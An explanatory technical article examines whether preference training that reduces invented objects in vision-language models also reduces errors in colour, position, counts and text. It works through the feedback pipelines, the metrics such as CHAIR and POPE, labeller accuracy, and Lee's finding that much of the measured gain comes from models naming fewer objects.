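# Does training that reduces hallucinated objects also reduce errors in attributes, relations, counts and text in images?

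## The kinds of error and how object hallucination is measured

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and describe a street to someone who cannot see it. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design as having three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into numbers, a language model that writes the answer, and an alignment network that connects them. Developers train the encoder and the language model separately, align them on images with matching text, and then fine-tune the result on instructions about images.

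Vision-language models often describe things that are not in the image, an error researchers call hallucination. The most studied kind is object hallucination, in which the model invents an object. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, calls preference optimization the standard way to reduce it. This method trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and in many versions another AI model decides which answer is better. It remains unclear whether models that invent fewer objects also make fewer mistakes about colours, positions, counts and text.

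Much of the direct evidence concerns LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. Even Lee's November 2026 study examines four trained versions of it. Newer models start from different error rates, so any of the figures that follow may not apply to them.

### Six kinds of error

A photograph shows three blue buses to the right of a shop called MILL CAFE. A model captions it "Two red buses stand to the left of a shop called HILL CAFE, next to a bench." The caption contains five errors, each of a different kind. The number of buses, their color, their position and the shop's name are wrong, and the caption includes a bench that isn't there.

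| Kind of error | What goes wrong | In the bus caption |
|---|---|---|
| Object existence | The model mentions, or affirms when asked, an object that is not in the image | a bench |
| Attribute | An object that is present gets a wrong colour, material or state | red for blue |
| Relation | The model states a wrong position or interaction between objects that are present | left for right |
| Counting | The model gives a wrong number of objects of a kind that is present | two for three |
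| Text reading | The model transcribes writing in the image wrongly, or bases an answer on a wrong transcription | HILL for MILL |
| Invented fine detail | The model adds a specific that nothing in the image supports | none, though "with peeling paint on its door" would be one |

Other papers classify errors differently. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) uses three classes (existence, attribute and relation), and *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests several error types, treats number as an attribute. When comparing "attribute" scores from two papers, it helps to check whether they include counting. Counting has its own row here because telling three buses from two is a different task from telling blue from red.

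In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked human annotators to correct the wrong segments in answers from 2023 models. Well over half of the corrections concerned something other than an object. Objects made up 41.2%, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes 10.0% and actions 5.3%, with the rest miscellaneous. The proportions will differ for a current model, and the list has no separate category for misread text.

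### How AI-feedback training works

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical recipe. The model being trained writes several answers to the same image and prompt, with only the random seed changed. A language model splits each answer into single claims, and a labeller, either another vision-language model or a copy of the same one, judges each claim against the image. Answers are then paired, and the one with fewer rejected claims is marked as preferred. The model trains on these pairs. The published run repeated the cycle four times, with 4,000 instructions per round and fresh answers from the updated model each time.

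The training step itself is usually direct preference optimization, or DPO. Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to the preferences and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss function can do the work of both stages. It rests on how far training has shifted the log-probability of an answer $y$, written below as $\Delta(y)$. The loss for one preference pair compares the shifts of its two answers, and training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs:

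$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$$\text{loss for one pair} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

Here:

- $x$ is the input, in this case the image together with the prompt.
- $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood before training.
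- $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to that reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both shifts are 0 and the loss for every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, as in the RLAIF-V run, and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the term inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.46 and the loss falls to about 0.49. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

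The probabilities in the formula are for whole answers. Each pair records which answer was preferred, but the standard loss doesn't mark the words that decided the preference. Some variants do mark them, such as RLHF-V, which gives extra weight to the segments that humans corrected. With plain DPO, the difference must be learned from many pairs.

### How researchers measure invented objects

The oldest of the common metrics is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It compares the objects in a caption with the objects known to be in the image and comes in two forms:

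$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one such mention}}{\text{all captions}}$$

CHAIR counts only objects in 80 fixed categories from COCO, a large set of annotated photographs. A table of synonyms maps words such as "player" to categories such as "person". In one of the paper's examples, the caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the three listed objects in the caption is wrong, so CHAIRi is 0.33, and CHAIRs for that single caption is 1.

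The only listed objects in the bus caption are the bus and the bench. The bench is wrong, so CHAIRi is 1/2. Removing the words "next to a bench" lowers CHAIRi to 0, a perfect score, but the caption still reports two red buses to the left of the HILL CAFE. Four of the five errors remain, and CHAIR counts none of them because "bus" is a correct mention whatever its colour, number or position.

CHAIRi counts repeated mentions, so a model can lower its rate by repeatedly mentioning an object that is in the image. In Lee's test on COCO images, 57 to 65% of object mentions repeated a category that the same caption had already named. CHAIRi also depends on the prompt. When Li and colleagues tested the original LLaVA, it was 10.5% for "a short caption" and 18.8% for "a brief description", which produced captions about 40% longer. Comparing a model before and after training therefore requires the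 same prompt both times, and preferably a check on caption length.

Object HalBench applies the same idea to long descriptions. The version that Yu and colleagues set up for RLHF-V uses 300 COCO images and eight prompts that ask for detailed descriptions, and it reports two rates. The mention-level rate corresponds to CHAIRi. The response-level rate resembles CHAIRs, but its denominator includes only responses that mention at least one COCO object. ChatGPT, rather than word matching, extracts the objects from each description. Four of the eight prompts explicitly ask the model to describe colours, but ChatGPT is prompted to return object names without properties such as colour or material, so the model's statements about colour are not scored.

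POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids captions altogether. It asks "Is there a bench in the image?" and accepts yes or no. Half the questions name an object that is present and half name one that is absent. The absent objects come from three kinds of sampling:

- random: any object that the image lacks;
- popular: the objects most frequent in the dataset that the image lacks;
- adversarial: absent objects that most often appear alongside the ones present, as a bench might with a bus.

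*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a test with 500 images and six questions per image for each of three kinds of sampling, which gives 9,000 questions per dataset. A wrong "yes" is an object hallucination. If TP is the number of correct yes answers, FP the number of wrong yes answers and FN the number of wrong no answers, then precision is TP/(TP+FP), recall is TP/(TP+FN), and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Papers usually report these with accuracy and the share of yes answers. That share deserves more attention than it gets, because a model that answers yes to everything scores 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.7%. mPLUG-Owl, a 2023 model, answered yes to 96% of the random-split questions and reached an F1 of 68%.

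POPE tests only for what its paper calls coarse-grained hallucination, and leaves number, attributes and positions to future work. A model that correctly answers that an image contains a bus and no bench is scored right on both questions, though it could still get the color of the bus wrong. *H-POPE* (2024) later extended the same polling method to attributes.

### The question in exact form

For each kind of error $k$, let $e_k$ be its rate, for instance wrong colours as a share of the colours stated. The quantity of interest is the relative fall:

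$$r_k = \frac{e_k^{\text{before}} - e_k^{\text{after}}}{e_k^{\text{before}}}$$

The question is how large $r_k$ is for attributes, relations, counts, text and fine detail in a model whose $r_k$ for objects is known to be large. Dividing by the starting rate matters because some types of error are more common than others before training. In the human evaluation of RLHF-V, the share of answers with an object error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, and the share with a number error fell from 26.0% to 14.4%. The two drops are almost equal in percentage points, but the relative falls are 35% and 45%. The share with a position error fell from 16.4% to 7.5%, a relative fall of 54%.

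So other types of error can fall, and by more than object errors do. But the people giving feedback in that study corrected positions and numbers directly, so it is poor evidence for transfer, where training that measurably reduces one type of error also reduces another. The recipe also included ordinary training on a question-answering dataset. The evaluation had only 146 samples, so the number of answers with position errors fell from about 24 to 11.

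Training with AI feedback in RLAIF-V cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's responses with hallucinated objects on Object HalBench from 54.5% to 10.5%, a relative fall of 81%. When human judges counted answers with an error of any kind, the rate went from 67.1% to 44.5%, a relative fall of 34%. Part of this gap may come from the way answers are counted, because an answer leaves the any-error count only when its last error disappears. The bus caption, for example, would still be wrong without its bench. The two tests also use different images and prompts, so the gap alone doesn't show that other errors failed to improve. Testing that would require separate rates for each type of error.

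### Reasons to expect other errors to fall

The main argument that training against object hallucination should also reduce other errors is that they share a cause. Language models learn from text which words tend to go together, and researchers call these expectations language priors. Jing and Du attribute existence, attribute and relation errors to models relying too much on these priors and too little on the image. The evidence for this is decent for objects. Rohrbach and colleagues found in 2018 that captioning models that hallucinated more also made errors that a text-only model would predict. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that roughly half of the objects invented by the models they tested were among the ten most frequent in COCO. Training a model to rely more on the image when it names objects might therefore also reduce errors in attributes such as colour. *NoLan* (2026) gives this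 some support. Its method suppresses language priors while the model writes, and attribute scores improved along with object scores on every model tested.

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied five models, including the fairly recent Qwen3-VL-8B. They located the components that were most active when a model wrongly said an absent object was present, and turned them down. These errors fell by 40 to 76% on POPE's adversarial questions. With the same settings, relation errors on AMBER fell by 36 to 47% in three of the five models, while attribute errors fell in only two, by 23% and 17%. The relation result is encouraging, but AMBER's relation questions ask whether two objects are in direct contact, so it may not extend to relations such as left and right.

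The other way training can reduce these errors is by making the model more cautious. A model penalised for unsupported claims may make fewer claims of every kind, for example by not stating an object's colour. In the extreme case it leaves the buses out of the caption, which also removes any errors about their colour, number and position. Errors per caption then fall even though the model is no better at recognising what is in the image. Lee likewise notes that an object hallucination rate can fall simply because the model names fewer objects.

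### Reasons to doubt it

Recognizing that an image contains no bench, counting buses, and telling an M from an H are different visual tasks. A model might recognize that the bench is absent but lack the resolution to tell the letters apart. If the encoder has not preserved that detail, paying more attention to the image would not help.

Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, tested the shared-cause argument on attributes. They asked three small models yes/no questions about colour, material and state, once with the real image and once with a blank grey one. If language priors drove the errors, a model's leaning towards "yes" on the grey image should predict its wrong answers on the real one, but the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.18. They report much higher correlations for the score with the real image, but these mean less than they seem to because that score determines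 the answer. Colour was a partial exception, because colour words that drew a stronger "yes" on the grey image also drew more false "yes" answers. There was no such relation for materials.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two existing methods of suppressing priors on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The rate of wrongly affirmed colours rose from 33.8% to 38.0% with one and 36.5% with the other, while the rate for materials stayed at 15.7%. These results seem to conflict with NoLan's, but the methods and question sets differ, so neither study refutes the other. Counting false affirmations does, however, measure the error at issue more directly than a general attribute score. None of these experiments trained a model on preferences. They make transfer more plausible for relations than for materials, but they don't establish how large it would be.

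The remaining doubt concerns the training signal. Suppose the model samples two captions of the bus photograph. The first is "Two red buses stand to the left of a shop called HILL CAFE." The second is "Three blue buses stand to the right of a shop called MILL CAFE, next to a bench." The first gets the number, colour, side and name wrong, while the second is wrong only about the bench. A labeller that checks every claim therefore prefers the second, but one that checks only objects prefers the first. If the object-only labels are used for training, DPO raises the probability of the first caption, and the model's CHAIR score improves despite the four errors.

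## Check which errors the training feedback could detect

In preference training, the labeller decides which differences between two answers matter. If the labeller ignores wrong counts, training doesn't directly reward better counting, so any fall in counting errors would be transfer from training on other differences.

For any trained model, it is worth looking up which objects the feedback's labeller could name, which kinds of error it labelled, how much each kind counted, and how often the labeller was right about each kind. Anyone who can run the labelling step can also test it directly by changing one detail in a correct caption, such as blue to red or three to two, and comparing the scores of the two versions. If the scores are always equal, the feedback doesn't cover that detail.

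### A labeller that checks only objects

CHAIR-DPO is a real method that uses an object-only labeller like the one in the bus example. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) used the CHAIR metric as the training feedback. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and the object detector DETR lists the COCO objects it finds in the image. Any COCO object that an answer mentions but the detector did not find counts as hallucinated. The answer with the lower CHAIRi becomes the preferred one.

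Suppose the two answers are "Three blue buses stand to the right of a shop called MILL CAFE" and "Two red buses stand to the left of a shop called HILL CAFE." Each mentions one COCO object, the bus, which is in the image. Both answers therefore have a CHAIRi of 0, so they tie. Compagnoni and colleagues discarded all ties, which removed nearly 90% of their data. About 70,000 pairs remained for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77,000 for LLaVA-MORE-8B, a similar model built on a newer language model.

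The two answers in a remaining pair can still differ in colour or number, but those differences don't affect which answer is preferred, so the preferred answer may be right or wrong about either. Over tens of thousands of pairs this should mostly cancel out, unless answers that invent objects also tend to get colours and counts wrong. In that case the pairs give some indirect feedback about colours and counts, but it isn't safe to assume this without checking a sample.

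The detector also introduces errors. Rohrbach and colleagues built CHAIR on both object labels and human captions, because using either alone counted too many real objects as hallucinated. CHAIR-DPO uses only the detector's list. If DETR misses a real bench, a caption that mentions the bench scores worse than one that doesn't, so training favours the omission.

### What the 80 categories leave out

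COCO's 80 categories cover common things such as people, vehicles, animals, food and furniture. They do not include trees, doors, windows or street lamps, so CHAIR does not penalize a caption for inventing a street lamp. The synonym lists add words but no categories. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* gives the example of "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle", which all map to "dog". CHAIR therefore counts no error when a model calls a chihuahua a poodle.

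Word matching can even count a correct colour as an error. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) point out in *ALOHa* that CHAIR sometimes mistakes the adjective "orange" for the fruit. A caption that describes an orange bus could then score worse than one that wrongly calls the bus red.

ALOHa is their open-vocabulary alternative, which has no fixed list of objects. A language model extracts objects from the caption being evaluated and from captions that people wrote for the same image. A detector adds more objects to the list from the human captions. ALOHa then pairs objects across the two lists to maximize their total similarity in meaning, and gives each object in the evaluated caption a score from 0 to 1. The caption's overall score is the lowest of these.

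To compare the two measures, Petryk and colleagues took captions with known errors and counted how often each measure pointed to an object that really was wrong:

| Test captions | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| COCO images, with errors that experts had labelled | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| COCO images, with one COCO object swapped for another | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| Images with objects beyond the COCO list, also with swaps | 14.4% | 45.2% |

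The paper's abstract reports that ALOHa finds "13.6% more" hallucinated objects in the expert-labelled set, but the gap is 13.6 percentage points, and ALOHa's rate is about three times CHAIR's. Both rates are low partly because the set includes wrong verbs and relations. CHAIR does best where every wrong object comes from its own list. Training a model with CHAIR-DPO and testing it on Object HalBench creates the same situation, because both use the same 80 categories. With the weakest setting of $\beta$, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with a hallucinated object fell from 47.4% to 8.6% on that test. The fall is real for those categories, but the test doesn't measure how many other objects, such as street lamps, the model still invents.

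ALOHa also partly checks attributes, because it keeps adjectives with their nouns. "Purple shirt" gets a lower score when the human captions contain "white shirt". This works only if a human caption includes the colour. Petryk and colleagues leave actions and quantities to future work.

OpenCHAIR stays closer to the original metric. It removes the limit of 80 categories but still scores only objects. According to *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), its test images come from a text-to-image model, which makes it easy to include unusual objects, and a language model judges each object that a caption mentions. The model labels each object real, hallucinated or uncertain, according to *AdaIAT* (2026). The hallucination rate is the number of objects labeled hallucinated divided by the number labeled either hallucinated or real.

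A later measure, *OVFact*, needs no human captions. It uses tools that can locate objects of any named kind in an image, so developers can get feedback on objects outside COCO without a fixed list. It combines accuracy and coverage in one score. Its developers also used it to filter training data. Models trained on the filtered set, which was 2.5 to 5 times smaller than the original, wrote more accurate long captions without becoming less descriptive.

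### A yes/no question for every claim

RLAIF-V can in principle give feedback on any factual statement, because it splits each answer into factual claims and prefers the answer with fewer rejected claims. The red-bus caption might become four claims: there are two buses, the buses are red, they stand to the left of a shop, and the shop's name is HILL CAFE. The language model that splits the answer also turns each claim into a question, such as "Are the buses red?" The labeller, LLaVA-NeXT 34B in the main run, answers each question using the image. A claim is rejected if the labeller gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". RLAIF-V keeps at most two pairs of answers for each prompt.

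A perfect labeller would reject all four claims about the red buses. Every rejected claim counts the same, whether it concerns a whole bench or one letter on a sign. The prompts can also elicit errors about text, because they come from seven datasets, including TextVQA, whose questions require reading words in the image.

The number of rejections depends on how the claims are phrased. If the splitter produces "There are two red buses" as a single claim, an answer that gets both the number and the color wrong receives only one rejection. An answer can also avoid rejections by making fewer claims. Yu and colleagues drop some pairs so that preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length, but two answers of equal length can contain different numbers of claims.

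What the feedback teaches about each kind of error depends on the labeller. For errors of kind $k$, let $h_k$ be the probability that it rejects a wrong claim and $f_k$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. Replacing a correct claim with a wrong one then raises the expected number of rejections by

$$h_k - f_k$$

A perfect labeller scores 1. A labeller that accepts every claim about counts has $h_k = f_k = 0$, so it scores 0 and its feedback carries no information about counting errors. One that rejects half of all such claims at random also scores 0, and adds noise. Suppose a labeller rejects 90% of invented objects and 10% of real ones, but 40% of wrong counts and 20% of correct ones. It scores 0.8 on objects and 0.2 on counts, so on average an invented object lowers an answer's rating four times as much as a wrong count does, even though the pipeline gives them equal weight. A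 few hundred claims, half of them known to be correct and half known to be wrong, are enough for a rough estimate of these scores.

Yu and colleagues instead checked whole pairs, and human evaluators judged the preferred answer at least as good as the other in 96.7% of them. This agreement fell to 83.3% when the pipeline ranked answers by the percentage of claims rejected rather than the number, and to 66.7% when the labeller graded each full answer without splitting it into claims. Splitting clearly helps, but these percentages are all exact thirtieths, so the samples may have been small. A labeller could also do well on whole pairs while being poor at one kind of claim.

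The labeller, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, may be weaker on errors other than hallucinated objects. On Object HalBench, 12.6% of its responses contained a hallucinated object, while in the human evaluation, which counts errors of every kind, 53.4% had at least one error. The two tests use different prompts, and checking a claim is easier than writing a description, so the gap is only a reason to test the labeller on other kinds of error.

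### Labels for type and severity

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more detailed feedback in HSA-DPO, a method described in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*. First, GPT-4 or GPT-4V (the version that accepts images) labelled a small set of answers sentence by sentence. GPT-4 checked image descriptions against human annotations of the objects, their attributes and their positions, while GPT-4V checked answers to reasoning questions against the image. The model gave each wrong sentence a type (object, attribute or relationship), a severity score and a reason for both.

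Xiao and colleagues then trained an open model on these labels to detect errors and used it to check a much larger set of answers. Another model rewrote each faulty answer using the detector's findings. The rewrite became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. Counts and misread text have no label of their own, so a wrong number of buses has to go under one of the three labels, or the detector may miss it.

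The severity scale has three levels:

- 1 for a minor detail that hardly changes the picture of the scene;
- 2 for a noticeable detail that is wrong but leaves the scene understandable;
- 3 for a serious error or an entirely made-up element that changes how a reader understands the scene.

Xiao and colleagues argue that, in certain scenarios, correcting invented objects should take priority over correcting wrong colours. Their loss puts this into practice with one extra factor, $S$. It is the average severity over all sentences of the rejected answer, with 0 for each correct sentence:

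$$\text{loss for one pair} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - S\,\Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

If a rejected description has four sentences and its only error is an invented bench with a score of 3, $S$ is 3/4. If the error is instead a wrong colour with a score of 1, $S$ is 1/4. At the start of training, the push against the rejected answer is proportional to $S$, so it is three times as strong for the bench as for the colour. The push towards the preferred answer is the same in both cases.

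Standard DPO corresponds to $S = 1$, so in this example the severity factor weakens the push against both rejected answers, and reduces it to a quarter for the colour error. The push is stronger than under standard DPO only if an answer's average severity is above 1, as with two invented objects in four sentences. A longer description lowers $S$, so the same bench in eight sentences gives $S = 3/8$.

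The score applies to the whole answer, so if the description with the bench also calls the buses red, training pushes against both statements with the same factor. A wrong colour can also receive a high score on its own, for example if a caption calls a red traffic light green. The weighting therefore gives more weight to errors that GPT-4 rates as serious, which will often but not always be errors about objects.

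Severity weighting made a modest difference. With the same pairs, 6.7% of responses on Object HalBench contained a hallucinated object under standard DPO, compared with 5.3% under severity weighting. When Xiao and colleagues removed the detector and had the other model rewrite answers without its findings, the rate was 42.1%. What the detector finds therefore matters far more than how the loss weights it. How often each kind of error appears in the pairs also matters, because a model can't learn much about an error from a few examples, and the paper describes relationship errors as scarce in its preference data.

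### Checking answers against written annotations

*Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced HA-DPO, in which GPT-4 checks descriptions without access to the image. It compares each sentence with annotations from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described many small regions of each photograph. The average image has 21 annotated objects, 18 attributes and 18 relationships. GPT-4 marks each sentence as correct, hallucinated or impossible to judge, and corrects the hallucinated ones. It then rephrases the original and corrected descriptions in a common style, so that the model being trained doesn't just learn to prefer GPT-4's style.

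This check can catch a wrong colour or position if an annotator recorded the right one. It is unreliable for anything the annotators left out, because a missing annotation is only weak evidence that something is missing from the image. In one of the paper's examples, a description of skiers mentions a blue sky with some clouds. GPT-4 marks the sentence as a hallucination because no annotation mentions sky or clouds, and the corrected description omits both.

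The opposite mistake also occurs. The paper's evaluation uses the same kind of check, and in one example GPT-4 accepts a sentence about a woman in a white dress because the annotations mention a woman walking. The annotations shown with the example include a white bag but no dress.

Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements on about 250 sentences from 20 images. It was right on 88.3% of them, and on 95.8% after people added missing facts to the annotations. Only the evaluation set received these additions, so 88.3% is the better guide to the accuracy of the training labels. HA-DPO does not record error types, and it weights all pairs equally. The accuracy figure also combines all types of error.

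### How accurate labellers are on each kind of error

Xiao and colleagues report that, on a hand-labelled test set, their detector correctly judged whether a passage contained an error 87.3% of the time and chose the correct error type 74.3% of the time. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4V chose the correct type 40.6% of the time and LLaVA-1.6-34B did so 36.7% of the time. LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, so this model is close to RLAIF-V's labeller. LLaVA-1.6-34B caught every error, but only because it flagged nearly every passage.

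The 74.3% measures how well the detector sorts errors by type, not how many wrong colours or positions it finds. The type label does not enter the loss, so misclassifying an error does less harm than missing it. The 87.3% is a better measure of the quality of the pairs, but it covers all error types together.

While choosing a judge for their own benchmark, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V regularly misjudged which objects were present and how many there were. They gave no error rate, and GPT-4V is an old model. Still, their finding shows that a leading model of the time was unreliable even on existence, the error type that labellers supposedly handle best.

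In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people label about 104,000 sentences about images as correct or incorrect, then had vision-language models rate how well each sentence matched its image. AUROC is the percentage of pairs in which the correct sentence gets a higher rating than the incorrect one, so guessing gives 50. Gemini-3-Pro scored 79.8, GPT-5 scored 77.9, and LLaVA-NeXT 72B, a larger relative of RLAIF-V's labeller, scored 55.9. RLAIF-V's single claims are easier to judge than these whole sentences, but the low score still casts doubt on the quality of such an old labeller.

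Saito and colleagues also found that many of the models that wrote the captions made more attribute errors than any other kind. A labeller like CHAIR-DPO's would miss those errors.

Their results also bear on models that label their own answers, as in the second RLAIF-V run, where the model OmniLMM was both student and labeller. On GPT-5's captions, Gemini-3-Pro scored 75.8 and GPT-5 scored 69.8. On Gemini-3-Pro's captions, GPT-5 scored 60.4 and Gemini-3-Pro scored 54.2. Each model was worse than the other at finding errors in its own captions. A model that misreads a sign when it writes a caption may well misread it again when it checks the caption.

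Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed figures by error type in *DetailVerifyBench*. They gave models captions averaging over 200 words and asked them to mark every wrong word. Some captions contained real errors by Gemini-3-Pro, which human annotators had found. Others contained errors that a model had inserted, and a filter had removed those that GPT-5.2 could spot without the image. The table gives the share of wrong words that three models marked, first for real errors and then for inserted ones.

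| Kind of error | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 13% / 63% | 17% / 59% | 26% / 65% |
| Colour | 7% / 70% | 11% / 73% | 22% / 79% |
| Object category | 11% / 58% | 17% / 63% | 22% / 65% |
| Material | 9% / 63% | 22% / 57% | 37% / 67% |
| Spatial relation | 12% / 56% | 13% / 62% | 14% / 69% |
| Text | 26% / 86% | 37% / 87% | 38% / 89% |

Misread text was the easiest kind of error for all three models to find, in both sets. This is evidence against the worry that labellers can't see images in enough detail to read letters, at least for models from 2026. The order of the other kinds is less stable. Colour came second among inserted errors but last or nearly last among real ones for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. A labeller that does well on inserted colour errors may therefore still miss the ones a model actually makes.

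The low figures for real errors come from a task that requires marking words throughout a long caption. This is harder than answering one question about one claim, so the same models would probably do better as labellers in a pipeline like RLAIF-V. The table also leaves out false alarms, so it gives an estimate of $h_k$ but not of $f_k$. It has a row for objects of the wrong category but none for invented objects, so we can't tell from it whether labellers judge existence better than colour or number.

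Newer pipelines need the same check. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) uses a trained classifier to estimate the probability that each answer contains a hallucination, then uses these estimates to choose the preferred and rejected answers. Whether that feedback covers errors in counts or text depends on which errors are labeled as hallucinations in the classifier's training data.

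### The audit filled in for four pipelines

| Pipeline | Objects it can name | Errors it can detect | Weighting | Labeller accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-DPO | 80 COCO categories | Invented objects only | Lower CHAIRi wins; ties dropped | Depends on what DETR finds; no check of other errors |
| RLAIF-V | Any that the labeller recognises | Any factual claim, including counts and text; no type labels | Every rejected claim counts the same | 96.7% agreement on whole pairs, all types together |
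| HSA-DPO | Any that the detector recognises | Object, attribute and relationship errors; no separate label for counts or text | Average severity multiplies the rejected answer's term | 87.3% on whether there is an error; 74.3% on its type |
| HA-DPO | Any in the Visual Genome annotations | Any conflict with the annotations; no type labels | Every pair counts the same | 88.3% of sentences, all types together |

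## Check whether the model only names fewer objects

Suppose a street photograph contains four objects on the COCO list: a bus, a person, a car and a traffic light. A model's caption names the bus, the person, the car and a bench that isn't there. One of the four named objects is absent, so CHAIRi is 25%, and the caption covers three of the four real objects, or 75%. After training, the model names only the bus and the person. CHAIRi falls to 0, but coverage falls to 50%. The model may just have stopped naming objects it had low confidence in, including the car, without getting any better at detecting that the bench is absent.

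When a model leaves out objects that are wrong more often than the ones it still names, its error rate falls as well as its number of errors. A fall in CHAIR therefore needs to be reported with the share of real objects that the captions still mention.

### Making the base model stop earlier

Lee measured how much of the improvement a model can get without any change in what it sees. The study covers four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B: RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, HA-DPO and CSR. CSR learns from its own scores for its answers, corrected by a separate model that matches images with text. Each version described the same 500 COCO photographs (CHAIR-500) in response to the same request for detail. All four named fewer nonexistent objects than the base model, but they also covered fewer of the real ones. Lee calls the coverage of real objects "recall".

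| Model | CHAIRi | Recall | Object categories named per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 14.39% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 89.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 77.6 |
| CSR | 5.49% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75.1 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 83.5 |

A model writes a caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. One of these is an end-of-sequence token, which finishes the caption. Lee added a constant to that token's score in the base model. The larger the constant, the sooner the caption ends and the fewer objects it names. The model's weights stay the same, so its ability to recognize what is in the image doesn't change. *Less is More* (2024) had already proposed training models to end their answers in time to reduce hallucination, but Lee uses early stopping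 only for comparison.

A single run of the base model is enough to get the captions for every positive constant. This is because under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the token with the highest score, the shorter caption is the original cut off earlier. Lee used half of the images to choose the constant that brought the base model to the same recall as a trained model, then compared hallucination rates on the other half. Lee repeated this over five random splits, using each in both directions, to keep the choice from fitting the noise in one set of images.

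Let $H_{\text{base}}$ and $H_{\text{trained}}$ be the hallucination rates of the two models, and $H_{\text{stop}}$ the rate of the base model after early stopping has lowered its recall to that of the trained model. Then:

$$\text{raw gain} = H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{trained}}$$

$$\text{remaining gain} = H_{\text{stop}} - H_{\text{trained}}$$

$$\text{stopping share} = 1 - \frac{\text{remaining gain}}{\text{raw gain}}$$

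On CHAIR-500, RLAIF-V's raw gain is 11.00 points (14.39 − 3.39), but at equal recall the gain is only 4.26 points. Cutting the base model's captions short therefore reproduces 61% of the improvement (1 − 4.26/11.00), which is the stopping share.

Lee repeated the comparison on 500 other COCO images and on AMBER. Each cell below gives the raw gain, the remaining gain and, in brackets, the stopping share.

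| Model | CHAIR-500 | Held-out COCO images | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.00 → 4.26 (61%) | 11.86 → 4.99 (58%) | 4.46 → 3.58 (20%) |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 → 2.39 (77%) | 11.84 → 4.61 (61%) | 4.39 → 1.56 (64%) |
| CSR | 8.90 → 1.28 (86%) | 9.62 → 2.46 (74%) | 3.09 → −0.10 (103%) |
| HA-DPO | 2.32 → −1.49 (164%) | 4.18 → 1.09 (74%) | 0.89 → −0.14 (115%) |

A share above 100% means the base model, stopped early, did better than the trained one. HA-DPO's shares are unreliable because its raw gain is so small that the 95% interval for its share on CHAIR-500 runs from −432% to 897%. Its remaining gain is a better measure, and Lee cannot distinguish it from zero on any of the three sets.

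### Why caption length is the wrong control

Longer captions offer more chances to make a mistake, so researchers often control for length. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024), for example, reports CHAIR with captions limited to 64 tokens and to 512 tokens. Controlling for length is sensible, but it would have missed most of what Lee found. When Lee matched the number of words instead of recall, early stopping reproduced only 0 to 24% of the gain on CHAIR-500.

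The trained models write captions of nearly normal length but name fewer objects, so word count alone doesn't reveal the drop. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the base model's but name about a third fewer object categories. Lee had to cut the base model's captions to about 52 words to lower their recall to that of RLAIF-V's captions, which are 93 words long.

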